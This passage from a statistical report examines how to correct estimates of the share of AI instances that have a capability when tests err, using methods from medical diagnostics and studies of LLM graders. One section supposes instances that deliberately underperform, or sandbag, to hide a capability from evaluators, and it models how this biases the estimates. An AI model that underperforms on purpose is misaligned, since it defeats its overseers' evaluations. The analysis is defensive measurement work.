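Medical tests have this problem too. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported "spectrum bias" in 1978, when they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between patients depending on, for example, how severe their disease was. A test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it where the disease is rarer, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016).

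*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* measured how much a convenient choice of validation cases can inflate a test's apparent performance. The study had results for 4,185 people from a general population. It then recalculated each test's performance using only the 615 clearest cases, people whose blood either strongly neutralised the COVID-19 virus or did not neutralise it at all. Measured sensitivity rose by nearly 10 percentage points for one test, 9 for another, and about 7 for a third, which then appeared to detect every case. Going from the full group to the clear cases is the same as going from fleet B to fleet A.

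Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013) reanalysed 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. Test accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in eight of the 23. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity followed no consistent pattern.

A decade later, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the exercise with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They ranked the studies within each meta-analysis by prevalence and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter, and the odds that it was negative for a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the bottom quarter,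 those ratios imply about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the top quarter.

A shift of that size would ruin the estimate in the running example, where 6.5% of instances test positive and the true share is 2%. If the evaluator validated the test in a group where capable instances are common and found a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected share would be −4.7%.

The review can't show how much of the difference comes from the mix of patients. Murad and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, and note that only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews behind their data discussed it. An imperfect reference standard may also contribute, since it misses more people where the disease is more common and so lowers the measured specificity there. Murad and colleagues also excluded studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, because the researchers' recruitment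 determines the prevalence in such studies. A validation study built from created known positives and chosen known negatives has the same design, so the review's figures may not show how large the effect would be there.

Murad and colleagues advise doctors to compare the prevalence in their own setting with that in the validation study, because a large difference may indicate a different mix of patients. A large difference is a useful warning sign, but a similar prevalence is little evidence that the error rates are the same. Fleets A and B, for example, have the same true share and very different error rates. Evaluators also don't know the fleet's true share in advance, but they do have the distribution of scores.

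### Groups with different error rates

Error rates can also vary with characteristics other than closeness to the threshold. Epidemiologists call this *differential misclassification*. The test may err more often on heavily adapted instances than on lightly adapted ones, or in one domain than another. An instance fine-tuned on security reports may pass without having the skill because its training material resembled the test tasks. One fine-tuned to write legal letters may have the skill but answer in a format that the scoring script can't parse.

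Suppose 800 of the 1,000 surveyed instances are lightly adapted and 200 are heavily adapted. The test's sensitivity is 80% in both groups, but it correctly identifies 97.5% of incapable instances in the first group and only 85% in the second.

| | Lightly adapted | Heavily adapted | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Apparent share | 3.3% | 18.9% | 6.4% |
| Corrected with a single specificity of 95% | −2.3% | 18.5% | 1.9% |
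| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 1% | 6% | 2% |

A single specificity of 95%, the average for this mix, gives nearly the right answer for the whole fleet because the errors in the two groups cancel. It gives very wrong answers for each group separately. The whole-fleet figure also stays right only while the validation study and the survey contain the groups in the same proportions. If the evaluator had validated the test only on lightly adapted instances, perhaps because they are easier to obtain, the corrected share for the fleet would be 5.0%.

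Edwards and colleagues set out the remedy in three steps:

1. Estimate sensitivity and specificity separately in each group.
2. Apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator in each group, with that group's apparent share and error rates.
3. Average the corrected shares, giving each group a weight equal to its proportion of the fleet.

In the example, the last step is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

Splitting the fleet into two groups barely changes the precision of the overall estimate. With 50 known positives and 100 known negatives in each group, the same total as in the running example, the standard error for the whole fleet is 2.2 points, compared with 2.3 without the split. The estimate for the heavily adapted group is much less certain. It is 6% with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish it from zero.

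Estimating error rates separately for each group takes more known instances as the number of groups grows. Three domains and three degrees of adaptation make nine groups, so 200 known negatives divided among them leave about 22 each. Even if the test cleared all 22, the false-positive rate in that group could be as high as about 14% by the rule of three. Each group also needs known positives, which the evaluator may have to create separately. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* warns that measuring specificity takes a very large validation study when a disease is rare, and correcting each group separately multiplies that requirement. The hierarchical model that Gelman and Carpenter used for antibody tests is a compromise, because it pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average.

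A difference in error rates between groups can be too small to detect but still large enough to matter. Suppose the specificity is 95% in one group and 92.5% in another, and the evaluator has 100 known negatives from each. The standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so a gap of 2.5 points would usually go unnoticed. Applying the first group's specificity to the second would raise the second group's corrected share by about 3.3 points, which is more than the true share of the fleet above the threshold in the running example. An evaluator should therefore choose the groups before the validation study, based on what could plausibly cause errors, and not merge them just because a significance test found no difference.

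Sometimes researchers can't tell from a survey which group a case belongs to. In 2020, researchers in Juba, South Sudan, estimated how many residents had antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Mild infections may leave fewer antibodies than severe ones, and the researchers had no record of how ill each participant had been. *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba* describes how they assumed that 80% of past infections in Juba had been mild, then resampled validation data on mild and severe cases from Boston in that proportion. This gave an average sensitivity of 65.5%.

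The earlier preprint, *Seroprevalence of anti-SARS-CoV-2 IgG antibodies in Juba, South Sudan*, used the same approach and found a sensitivity of 64.7%. The raw share was 22.3%. The researchers had set the pass mark so that no samples from before the pandemic tested positive, so the corrected share is 22.3% divided by 64.7%, or 34.5%. The preprint's own estimate, which also used participants' demographic data, was 38.5% (interval 32.1% to 46.8%). An evaluator who believes that most capable instances in a fleet are only just above the threshold could weight the known positives in the same way. The result depends on the assumed mix, so the evaluator should report results for several mixes.

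### Borrowed error rates in a comparison of two models

Measuring a grader's error rates for every model costs labels, so it is tempting to measure them on one model and reuse them for the next. Fiedler studied what happens when the rates differ, and derived the error that borrowing introduces into the corrected share. In this report's terms, with many validation instances, it is:

error = [true share × sensitivity gap − (1 − true share) × specificity gap] ÷ J

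Each gap is the actual rate minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. Using fleet A's rates for fleet B gives a sensitivity gap of −0.127 and a specificity gap of −0.242, so the error is (0.1 × −0.127 + 0.9 × 0.242) ÷ 0.997, or 20.6 points. When capable instances are rare, nearly all of the error comes from the specificity gap. In Fiedler's examples most answers are correct, so the sensitivity gap matters more.

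In the case study, Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A larger model, Mistral Large, then graded the answers. The grader was given each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the grader's error rates and the rest to estimate the two models' accuracy. The benchmark's answer key gave their true accuracy for comparison.

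On biology questions, the grader was much worse at judging Gemma than Qwen:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% | −24.2 |
| Grader's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% | −4.7 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 | |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw accuracy according to the grader | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
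| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

Gemma was slightly more accurate, but the raw grades put it well behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the mistake worse, and the true difference was well outside the interval of −49.3 to −19.4 points. Gemma's raw score was 7 points too low, and its corrected score was 52 points too low.

When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Here that is −12.7 ÷ 0.382, or about −33. As long as J is positive, this division can enlarge the difference but can't change its sign, so if the raw comparison favors the wrong model, the corrected one will too, and by a larger margin.

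Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval for the difference then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because Gemma's J is so close to zero. That interval reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be useful. Another estimator, PPI++, got the direction right, but it put the difference at about 15 points and its interval missed the true value. When the grader barely distinguishes right from wrong answers, it makes sense to improve the grader.

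The mathematics questions are a more worrying case because the warning signs were mild. The grader's J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for the gap included zero, so an evaluator could have decided that it was safe to use the same error rates for both models. The two models were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of 0.3 points, but the raw difference was −4.6 points and the shared correction changed it to −8.9, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

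To isolate the cause, Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differs by five points, with the grader's sensitivity set equal to its specificity. With J fixed at 0.3 for the first model, the bias of the shared correction grew steadily as J for the second model rose. At a gap of 0.3 between the two J values, the shared correction was more biased than the raw grades, and its intervals covered the truth less often. Even a gap of 0.05 made the intervals unreliable at moderate values of J.

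Results from two small models on a few subjects show that graders can differ this much between ordinary models on ordinary questions, but not how often they do. A fleet whose owners started from different base models would face the same risk. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the gap, before sharing any rates. An interval that excludes zero rules out sharing, but including zero isn't enough to justify it. This check needs labelled answers from every model, so sharing saves much less labelling than expected. Estimating separate error rates for two models doubles the number of labels.

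### Errors that follow the sampling weights

Evaluators sometimes want to weight some instances more than others. A company might want to know what proportion of its customers' requests go to capable instances, so it would weight each instance by the number of requests it handles. The error rates must then be weighted the same way.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, address this problem for the image-sharing site Pinterest by estimating the share of daily views going to content that breaks a given policy. Each day the system draws a sample in which items with many views and a high automatic risk score are more likely to appear, and a language model labels each item. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so the oversampling doesn't bias it.

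If the language model errs more often on popular or risky items, the false-positive rate that distorts this share is the average weighted by views. A validation set assembled for convenience gives a different average. Dobi and colleagues derive this result but don't report how large the effect is on Pinterest. In a fleet of AI instances, it could be large. Suppose that a tenth of the incapable instances handle half of the requests that go to incapable instances, and that the test wrongly passes 14% of these busy instances and 4% of the others. Counting instances equally, the false-positive rate is 5%, as in the running example. Weighted by requests, it is 9%. If 2% of requests go to capable instances and the sensitivity is 80% throughout, the apparent share weighted by requests is 10.4%. Correcting it with the unweighted 5% gives 7.2%, while correcting it with the weighted 9% gives the true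 share of 2%.

Dobi and colleagues draw the validation items from the same daily sample, with the same selection probabilities, send them to human reviewers, and weight the results as they weight the estimate. They set the validation budget by the number of harmless items it must cover. Pinterest monitors the error rates but ordinarily publishes the uncorrected share, and the rule of thumb is to start correcting when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. By that rule, an evaluator with the running example's 5% false-positive rate and 6.5% apparent share would always correct.

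The sampling method could also reduce the number of instances that need full elicitation for validation. On Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the proportion of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. If some easily measured indicator worked as well for AI instances, an evaluator might find 100 known positives by fully eliciting 500 to 800 instances from the fleet instead of about 5,000. The weights limit this gain, however. In the Pinterest team's simulations, a moderate emphasis on risk narrowed the interval by almost half, but an extreme emphasis produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate emphasis did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

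### Instances that hide a capability

Some capable instances may never pass, however many times the evaluator runs the test. An instance might deliberately underperform, or an owner might have locked the skill behind a password. If the validation study contains no such instances, it overstates the test's sensitivity for the fleet. In the running example, suppose that half of the 20 capable instances always fail. The test correctly passes 8 of the other 10 (80%) and still wrongly passes 49 incapable instances. The apparent share falls from 6.5% to 5.7%, and the corrected share from 2% to about 0.9%.

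Antibody surveys have a milder version of the same problem. *Quantifying previous SARS-CoV-2 infection through mixture modelling of antibody levels* notes that researchers usually measure a test's sensitivity on people who had recent symptoms. These people tend to have more antibodies than those who never noticed an infection, so the measured sensitivity is too high and the corrected share too low. The problem is milder because people with unnoticed infections still have some antibodies that a survey can detect, whereas the results of an AI instance that fails exactly as an incapable one does contain no sign of its capability.

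For this reason, the survey can't reveal the problem, however many instances it tests. An apparent share of 5.7% could also come from a fleet with a true share of 0.9% and no hiding, or from one with a true share of 4.7% in which three quarters of the capable instances hide. Testing every instance would measure the 5.7% perfectly and still not distinguish between these fleets. The raw scores that separate fleet A from fleet B don't help either, because an instance that hides its capability can lower its score by any amount.

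What an evaluator can do is show how the answer depends on the *hidden fraction*, the proportion of capable instances that never test positive. The sensitivity in the fleet is then the validated sensitivity multiplied by (1 − hidden fraction), and the estimator becomes:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ [sensitivity × (1 − hidden fraction) + specificity − 1]

With 57 positives among 1,000 instances, and error rates from the usual 100 known positives and 200 known negatives, this gives:

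| Assumed hidden fraction | Corrected share | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 26% |

The estimated share rises slowly with the hidden fraction at first and then steeply. At a hidden fraction of 90% it would be 23%, and above about 93% the formula gives impossible answers. The survey places no other limit on the hidden fraction. If hidden instances pass by accident as often as incapable ones do, the evaluator only has to divide the ordinary corrected share by (1 − hidden fraction). For a hidden fraction of 50% this gives 1.9% instead of 2.0%, so the choice of assumption hardly matters until the fraction is high.

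The same adjustment applies when no instance tests positive. With 300 instances and a sensitivity of 80%, the upper limit on the capable share is 1.25%. It doubles to 2.5% if half the capable instances hide their ability.

The report should print the whole range, with a separate interval for each assumed fraction. Averaging over the fractions would produce a single figure that depends on how likely the evaluator thinks each one is, and readers couldn't see that judgement in the result. It is also useful to state how much hiding would change the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether that much is plausible for the fleet in question. For example, if a rule applies once 5% of a fleet is capable, the central estimate here would reach that level only if about 76% of the capable instances hid their ability.

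There is little evidence for any particular fraction of instances that hide a capability. Tests on password-locked models can show whether a test uncovers one kind of hiding, but not how common hiding is in a real fleet. The fraction is even harder to estimate for copies of one base model, because they could all share a habit learned in training. The fraction might then be close to either 0% or 100%, so a middle value such as 50% is a poor default. A middle value is more plausible when the instances come from many base models or when owners lock their copies independently.

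## When is another estimator better than Rogan–Gladen?

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses a validation study only to measure the test's error rates. If the validation instances are a random sample of the fleet, they also give a direct estimate of how common capable instances are. Other estimators use this information and are usually more precise. But most of them give badly wrong estimates when the evaluator chose how many capable instances to include in the validation study, for example by creating known positives through fine-tuning.

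### Combining cheap and trusted verdicts

In 1970, Tenenbein proposed *double sampling*, in which a researcher classifies one sample with both an accurate method and an error-prone method, and a second sample with only the error-prone method. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), which concerns a US Department of Agriculture survey that misclassified some farms, describes double sampling as a popular way to handle such errors. For AI instances, the accurate method is the reference standard, the sample that gets both assessments is the validation set, and the sample that gets only the error-prone test is the survey.

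Several estimators use these two samples. With each one, the evaluator measures some quantity in the validation set and assumes it is the same in the fleet.

The *reference-only estimate* ignores the cheap test. It is the proportion of validation instances that are capable, called the validation share below.

The *difference estimator* is the basis of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. The evaluator calculates how far the test overstates the share in the validation set, then subtracts that amount from the survey's apparent share. A later version, *PPI++*, adds a number λ (lambda) that controls how much the survey's test results count. A λ of 0 gives the reference-only estimate, and a λ of 1 gives the difference estimator. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the estimate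 the smallest variance.

The *predictive-value estimator* uses the proportion of positives that are capable and the proportion of negatives that are capable (the *false omission rate*). The evaluator measures both in the validation set and applies them to the survey's positives and negatives.

The *efficient-influence-function estimator* (EIF) comes from the theory of the smallest variance an estimator can achieve in large samples. For pass-or-fail results, it is the predictive-value estimator with the apparent share calculated from the survey and validation set combined. *Maximum likelihood* finds the true share, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed counts most probable.

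| Estimator | Formula | What must be the same in the fleet and the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-only | validation share | True share |
| Difference (PPI) | apparent share − (validation apparent share − validation share) | Gap between the apparent and true shares |
| PPI++ | validation share + λ × (apparent share − validation apparent share) | True share minus λ times the apparent share |
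| Predictive-value | apparent share × positive predictive value + (1 − apparent share) × false omission rate | Both predictive proportions |
| EIF | as above, with the apparent share from both samples | Both predictive proportions and the apparent share |
| Maximum likelihood | most probable values given all the counts | True share and both error rates |
| Rogan–Gladen | (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ J | Both error rates |

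### Constructed and outdated validation sets

Suppose the evaluator in the running example builds a validation set of 300 instances, half of them known positives. The test passes 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, so 42.5% of the set tests positive. The test understates the share in this set by 7.5 points but overstates the share in the fleet by 4.5 points. The difference estimator therefore adds 7.5 points to the fleet's apparent share of 6.5% and gives 14%, seven times the true share.

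The table shows each estimator's average estimate for this set and two others. In the last column, the evaluator validated the test on a random sample when 2% of the fleet was capable, and the share has since risen to 6%.

| | Random sample of the current fleet | Constructed set, half positives | Random sample from before the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True share** | **2%** | **2%** | **6%** |
| Reference-only | 2% | 50% | 2% |
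| Difference (PPI) | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Predictive-value | 2% | 22% | 2.7% |
| PPI++, EIF and maximum likelihood | 2% | 29% | 2.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer in all three cases because sensitivity and specificity, unlike the predictive proportions, don't depend on how common capable instances are.

*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) studies the outdated-sample problem for national statistics offices. An office might train a classifier to find solar panels in aerial photographs, check it by hand once, and then use it for several quarters. Earlier work had shown that the predictive-value estimator always has a smaller mean squared error than Rogan–Gladen if the checked sample is drawn at random from the current population. Meertens and colleagues asked what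 happens when the share changes but the error rates do not. They consider this plausible when the true status causes the features the classifier sees, as a disease causes symptoms. Capability likewise causes test results, although error rates can still change with the mix of instances.

They found that the predictive-value estimator misses a fixed fraction of any change, and that a larger validation set does not reduce this fraction. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% or less, the estimator misses at least 36% of the change. In the running example it misses 82%, because most positives in the old sample were false and the estimator counts most of the new ones as false too.

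After a small change in the true share, the predictive-value estimator is biased but can still be closer to the truth than Rogan–Gladen. With 300 random validation instances and 1,000 surveyed ones, its typical error is smaller until the true share has risen by about 2.5 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues simulated a related case with a language-model grader that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They fixed the true accuracy of the graded model at 50% and varied the accuracy in the validation set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range, while the difference estimator would give estimates from 40% to 60%. The simulation kept the grader's error rates constant, as Rogan–Gladen requires, so it shows what happens when only the share changes.

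### Random samples of the fleet

If the validation set is a random sample of the current fleet, every quantity in the table of formulas is the same for the validation set and the fleet, apart from chance. The difference estimator is then unbiased even if the test's error rates vary between instances. In the earlier example of 800 lightly and 200 heavily adapted instances, the test had different specificities in the two groups and overstated the fleet's share by 4.4 points. A random validation set would show the same overstatement on average, so the difference estimator would on average give the true share of 2%, even if the evaluator didn't know about the two groups.

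A random validation sample can also reveal hidden capabilities if the reference standard uncovers them. If half of the capable instances always fail the test, the apparent share is 5.7%, and the test overstates the true share by 3.7 points instead of 4.5. The validation sample shows this smaller gap, and subtracting it from the apparent share still gives the true share of 2%.

With a large random validation set, Rogan–Gladen is also right on average but less precise. The table compares standard errors when the evaluator tests 1,000 instances and both tests and fully assesses another 300 drawn at random.

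| Estimator | Standard error at a true share of 2% (points) | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-only | 0.81 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| Difference (PPI) | 1.52 | 2.07 | 2.53 |
| PPI++, EIF and maximum likelihood | 0.75 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.01 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

For a rare capability, fully assessing a random sample works better than testing instances and correcting the result with Rogan–Gladen. Fully assessing 300 random instances gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Testing 1,000 instances and correcting the result with 100 known positives and 200 known negatives gives 2.3 points, even though it takes the same number of reference assessments plus 1,000 tests. Most of the difference comes from false positives. Rogan–Gladen subtracts a false-positive rate that is larger than the true share and known only roughly, while a direct count contains no false positives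 if the reference standard is sound. The direct count is still imprecise relative to the true share, since it would find about six capable instances among the 300 (2%), which gives a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

An evaluator who draws the known negatives at random from the fleet, as suggested earlier, also gets a reference-only estimate without further testing. Finding 200 known negatives takes about 204 random draws, and the proportion of capable instances among those draws estimates the true share with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. This estimate is better than the one the evaluator would get by discarding that count and using only the error rates.

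### Why cheap tests help most near one half

When the true share is 2%, adding 1,000 cheap tests to the 300 full assessments lowers the standard error only from 0.81 to 0.75 percentage points, even with the best estimator. About 49 more full assessments would lower it by the same amount. When the true share is 50%, the same 1,000 tests lower the standard error as much as about 240 more full assessments would.

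The benefit depends on how closely the test result follows the truth across the fleet. The square of the correlation between the two is the largest fraction of the variance that unlimited cheap tests can remove. For the running example's test, it is 18% at a true share of 2% and 58% at 50%. At a true share of 2%, guessing that every instance is incapable is right 98% of the time, so the test adds little, and a positive result raises the probability of capability only to 25%. When half the fleet is capable, a positive result raises that probability from 50% to 94%. The benefit is greatest at a true share of 50% if the test's sensitivity and specificity are equal. For the running example's test, it peaks at about 35% and is almost as large at 50%.

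This affects how many full assessments an evaluator should plan for. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides sample-size formulas and an R package for studies of this kind, and its formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions are uninformative. For a standard error of 0.5 percentage points at a true share of 2%, an evaluator needs 784 full assessments without the test and about 642 with unlimited test results. For a standard error of 2.5 points at a true share of 50%, the figures are 400 and about 170.

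Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimator is worth using at all if the alternative is to spend the same trusted labels on a direct count. They assumed unlimited cheap verdicts and a random validation set. For the running example's test, their condition holds when the true share is between 12.5% and 67.5%. For a test with equal sensitivity and specificity, the range is:

- 6% to 94% if both are 95%
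- 17% to 83% if both are 90%
- empty if both are 85% or lower

At a true share of 2%, both rates would have to be above 98%.

### Results with language-model graders

Lee and colleagues tested Rogan–Gladen in simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human-labelled ones. They varied the true accuracy from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, with 10,000 runs at each setting. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the accuracy where the raw score is unbiased. Lang and Reiczigel's interval around the corrected score contained it close to 95% of the time at every setting.

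Lee and colleagues then used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they estimated how often each of six models won. They used 10% of the human votes for validation and treated the rest as the truth, repeating this over 100 random splits. The 95% intervals had coverage of 95% to 99%, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

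The correction improved the ranking of the six models in some cases and worsened it in others. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. When 40% of the votes were used for validation, the corrected scores gave the correct order more often, in 75% of splits against 61% for the raw scores.

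None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues plotted by sensitivity and specificity met the condition for beating a direct count on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Judging a preference between two answers may be harder than detecting whether an AI instance has completed a task, so we can't use these results to predict how good a capability test would be. But they show that an evaluator can't assume that adding a cheap test will improve the estimate.

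*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves how the estimators' variances rank in large samples under random validation. EIF, maximum likelihood and PPI++ with the best λ have the same variance, the smallest achievable. The difference estimator has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest unless the grader is perfect. The paper's simulations used 2,000 items, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of EIF and PPI++.

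The paper also tested the estimators on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 10% of the votes as validation data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the three best methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for the difference estimator, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be of much use. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and this especially hurts Rogan–Gladen because it divides by J. But the ordinary formula for a proportion, applied to just the 41 to 49 human votes in the validation sets, would give intervals only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The graders' verdicts therefore seem to have added no precision, and the comparison mainly shows how much Rogan–Gladen loses by ignoring the direct count of those votes.

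The two papers recommend different estimators because they make different assumptions about the validation set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* assumes a random validation sample and leaves changes in the true share to future work. Lee and colleagues expect the true share to differ between the validation set and the data being evaluated, since people often collect labelled examples to study a grader's mistakes and then reuse them for validation.

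### Maximum likelihood with bounded error rates

With few validation instances, maximum likelihood can settle on implausible error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keep the rates within limits. Each validation instance falls into one of four groups, and each surveyed instance into one of two:

- capable and positive: true share × sensitivity
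- capable and negative: true share × (1 − sensitivity)
- incapable and positive: (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)
- incapable and negative: (1 − true share) × specificity
- positive in the survey: apparent share
- negative in the survey: 1 − apparent share

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the number of instances in its group. A computer searches for the true share and error rates that maximize the likelihood, keeping each error rate within an interval calculated from the validation data. Shen and colleagues use a 75% interval that assumes all values are equally likely before seeing the data. For example, if 15 of 294 incapable instances tested positive, the specificity would have to lie between about 93% and 96%.

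The limits reduce the variance, but if the true error rates lie outside them, they introduce a bias that a larger study does not remove. Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes both rates at single values. In the running example with 300 random validation instances, their formulas give a standard error of 0.64 points if the fixed values are exactly right, compared with 0.75 without limits. An error of about 0.8 points in the fixed specificity cancels this gain. At a true share of 2%, an error in the specificity causes 49 times as much bias as an equal error in the sensitivity.

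In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the bounded method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with EIF and PPI++, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A version that estimated separate error rates for items on which the grader was more or less confident lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues note that their theory does not cover limits calculated from the same validation data as the likelihood, although this worked well in their experiments.

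This method also requires a random validation set, because the first four probabilities contain the true share. An evaluator with a constructed set can remove the true share from those four terms and use the validation counts only to estimate the error rates. The Bayesian model that Flor and colleagues tested does this, so it is safe in the same situations as Rogan–Gladen.

### Choosing an estimator

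Rogan–Gladen, or its Bayesian version, is the right choice when the evaluator created the known positives or chose the mix of instances. It also suits repeated surveys that reuse an old validation study, if the error rates have not changed.

PPI++ or EIF is better than Rogan–Gladen when the evaluator has a recent random sample of the fleet. When the capability is rare, the reference-only estimate is almost as precise and much simpler, and it avoids any error in implementing the less accurate test. If both the share and the error rates may have changed, no formula can correct the estimate using an old validation set, so the evaluator needs a new random sample.

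Some validation sets are random within groups but contain the groups in the wrong proportions, such as too many heavily adapted instances. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops versions of PPI for samples that differ from the fleet in such measured characteristics. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reviews related methods and explains that every kind of instance must have a reasonable chance of selection, and that these chances must be known or estimable. Known positives made by fine-tuning don't meet these conditions, because the evaluator selected them for being capable and they were never part of the fleet.

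For a rare capability, the cheap test can be more useful for choosing which instances to assess than for estimating the share. In the running example, an evaluator who can do 300 full assessments could assess all 65 positives and a random 235 of the 935 negatives. With the weighting described earlier, each capable instance found among the negatives would count as about four. This estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for fully assessing 300 random instances, and does not depend on error rates measured elsewhere.

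This estimate moves in jumps, though. The evaluator expects to find one capable instance among the 235 negatives and has about a 37% chance of finding none. With all 16 true positives confirmed, the estimate would be 1.6% with none, 2.0% with one and 2.4% with two, so an interval based on the normal distribution would be unreliable. Confirming only the positives and dividing the confirmed share by a sensitivity measured elsewhere avoids the jumps and has a slightly smaller standard error, 0.5 percentage points. But this method fails if the fleet contains capable instances that the test misses more often than it missed the known positives.

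## What can be done when no test is trusted as the reference?

Every correction so far relies on a reference standard, but even the fullest elicitation may miss capable instances. Medicine has the same problem. Walter and Irwig reviewed ways of dealing with it and noted that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests with unknown error rates can be enough if everyone in two groups takes both. The method uses a *latent class model*, which assumes that each individual belongs to one of two unobserved classes, here capable and incapable. Researchers can then estimate the size of the classes and the tests' error rates from how often the tests agree.

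### Two tests in two groups

Suppose an evaluator tests 2,000 instances that work in ordinary offices and 2,000 that work for security firms. Each instance attempts a simulated break-in (the network test) and a set of security puzzles (the puzzle test). Unknown to the evaluator, 10% of the office instances and 40% of the security instances are capable. The network test has the running example's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, and the puzzle test has 70% and 90%. On average, the evaluator would see:

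| | Office instances | Security instances |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 121 | 454 |
| Pass only the network test | 129 | 246 |
| Pass only the puzzle test | 199 | 226 |
| Pass neither | 1,551 | 1,074 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Only three of the four counts in each column are free, because they must add up to 2,000. That makes six free counts. There are also six unknowns: the true share in each group and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The evaluator can find them in four steps:

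1. **Compare the apparent shares.** The network test passes 12.5% of office instances and 35% of security instances, a gap of 0.225. The puzzle test passes 16% and 34%, a gap of 0.18. Each gap equals the test's J times *d*, the difference between the two true shares.
2. **Measure the excess agreement.** In the office group, 6.05% of instances pass both tests. If the results were unrelated, only 2% would (12.5% of 16%), so the excess is 0.0405. In the security group it is 0.108. When the tests err independently, this excess arises only because the group mixes capable and incapable instances. It equals true share × (1 − true share) × the two J values.
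3. **Remove the J values.** Multiplying the two gaps gives *d*² times the two J values, which is 0.0405. Dividing each excess by this number shows that true share × (1 − true share) is *d*² in the office group and 2.67 *d*² in the security group.
4. **Solve for the shares.** Only two pairs of shares fit: 10% and 40%, or 90% and 60%.

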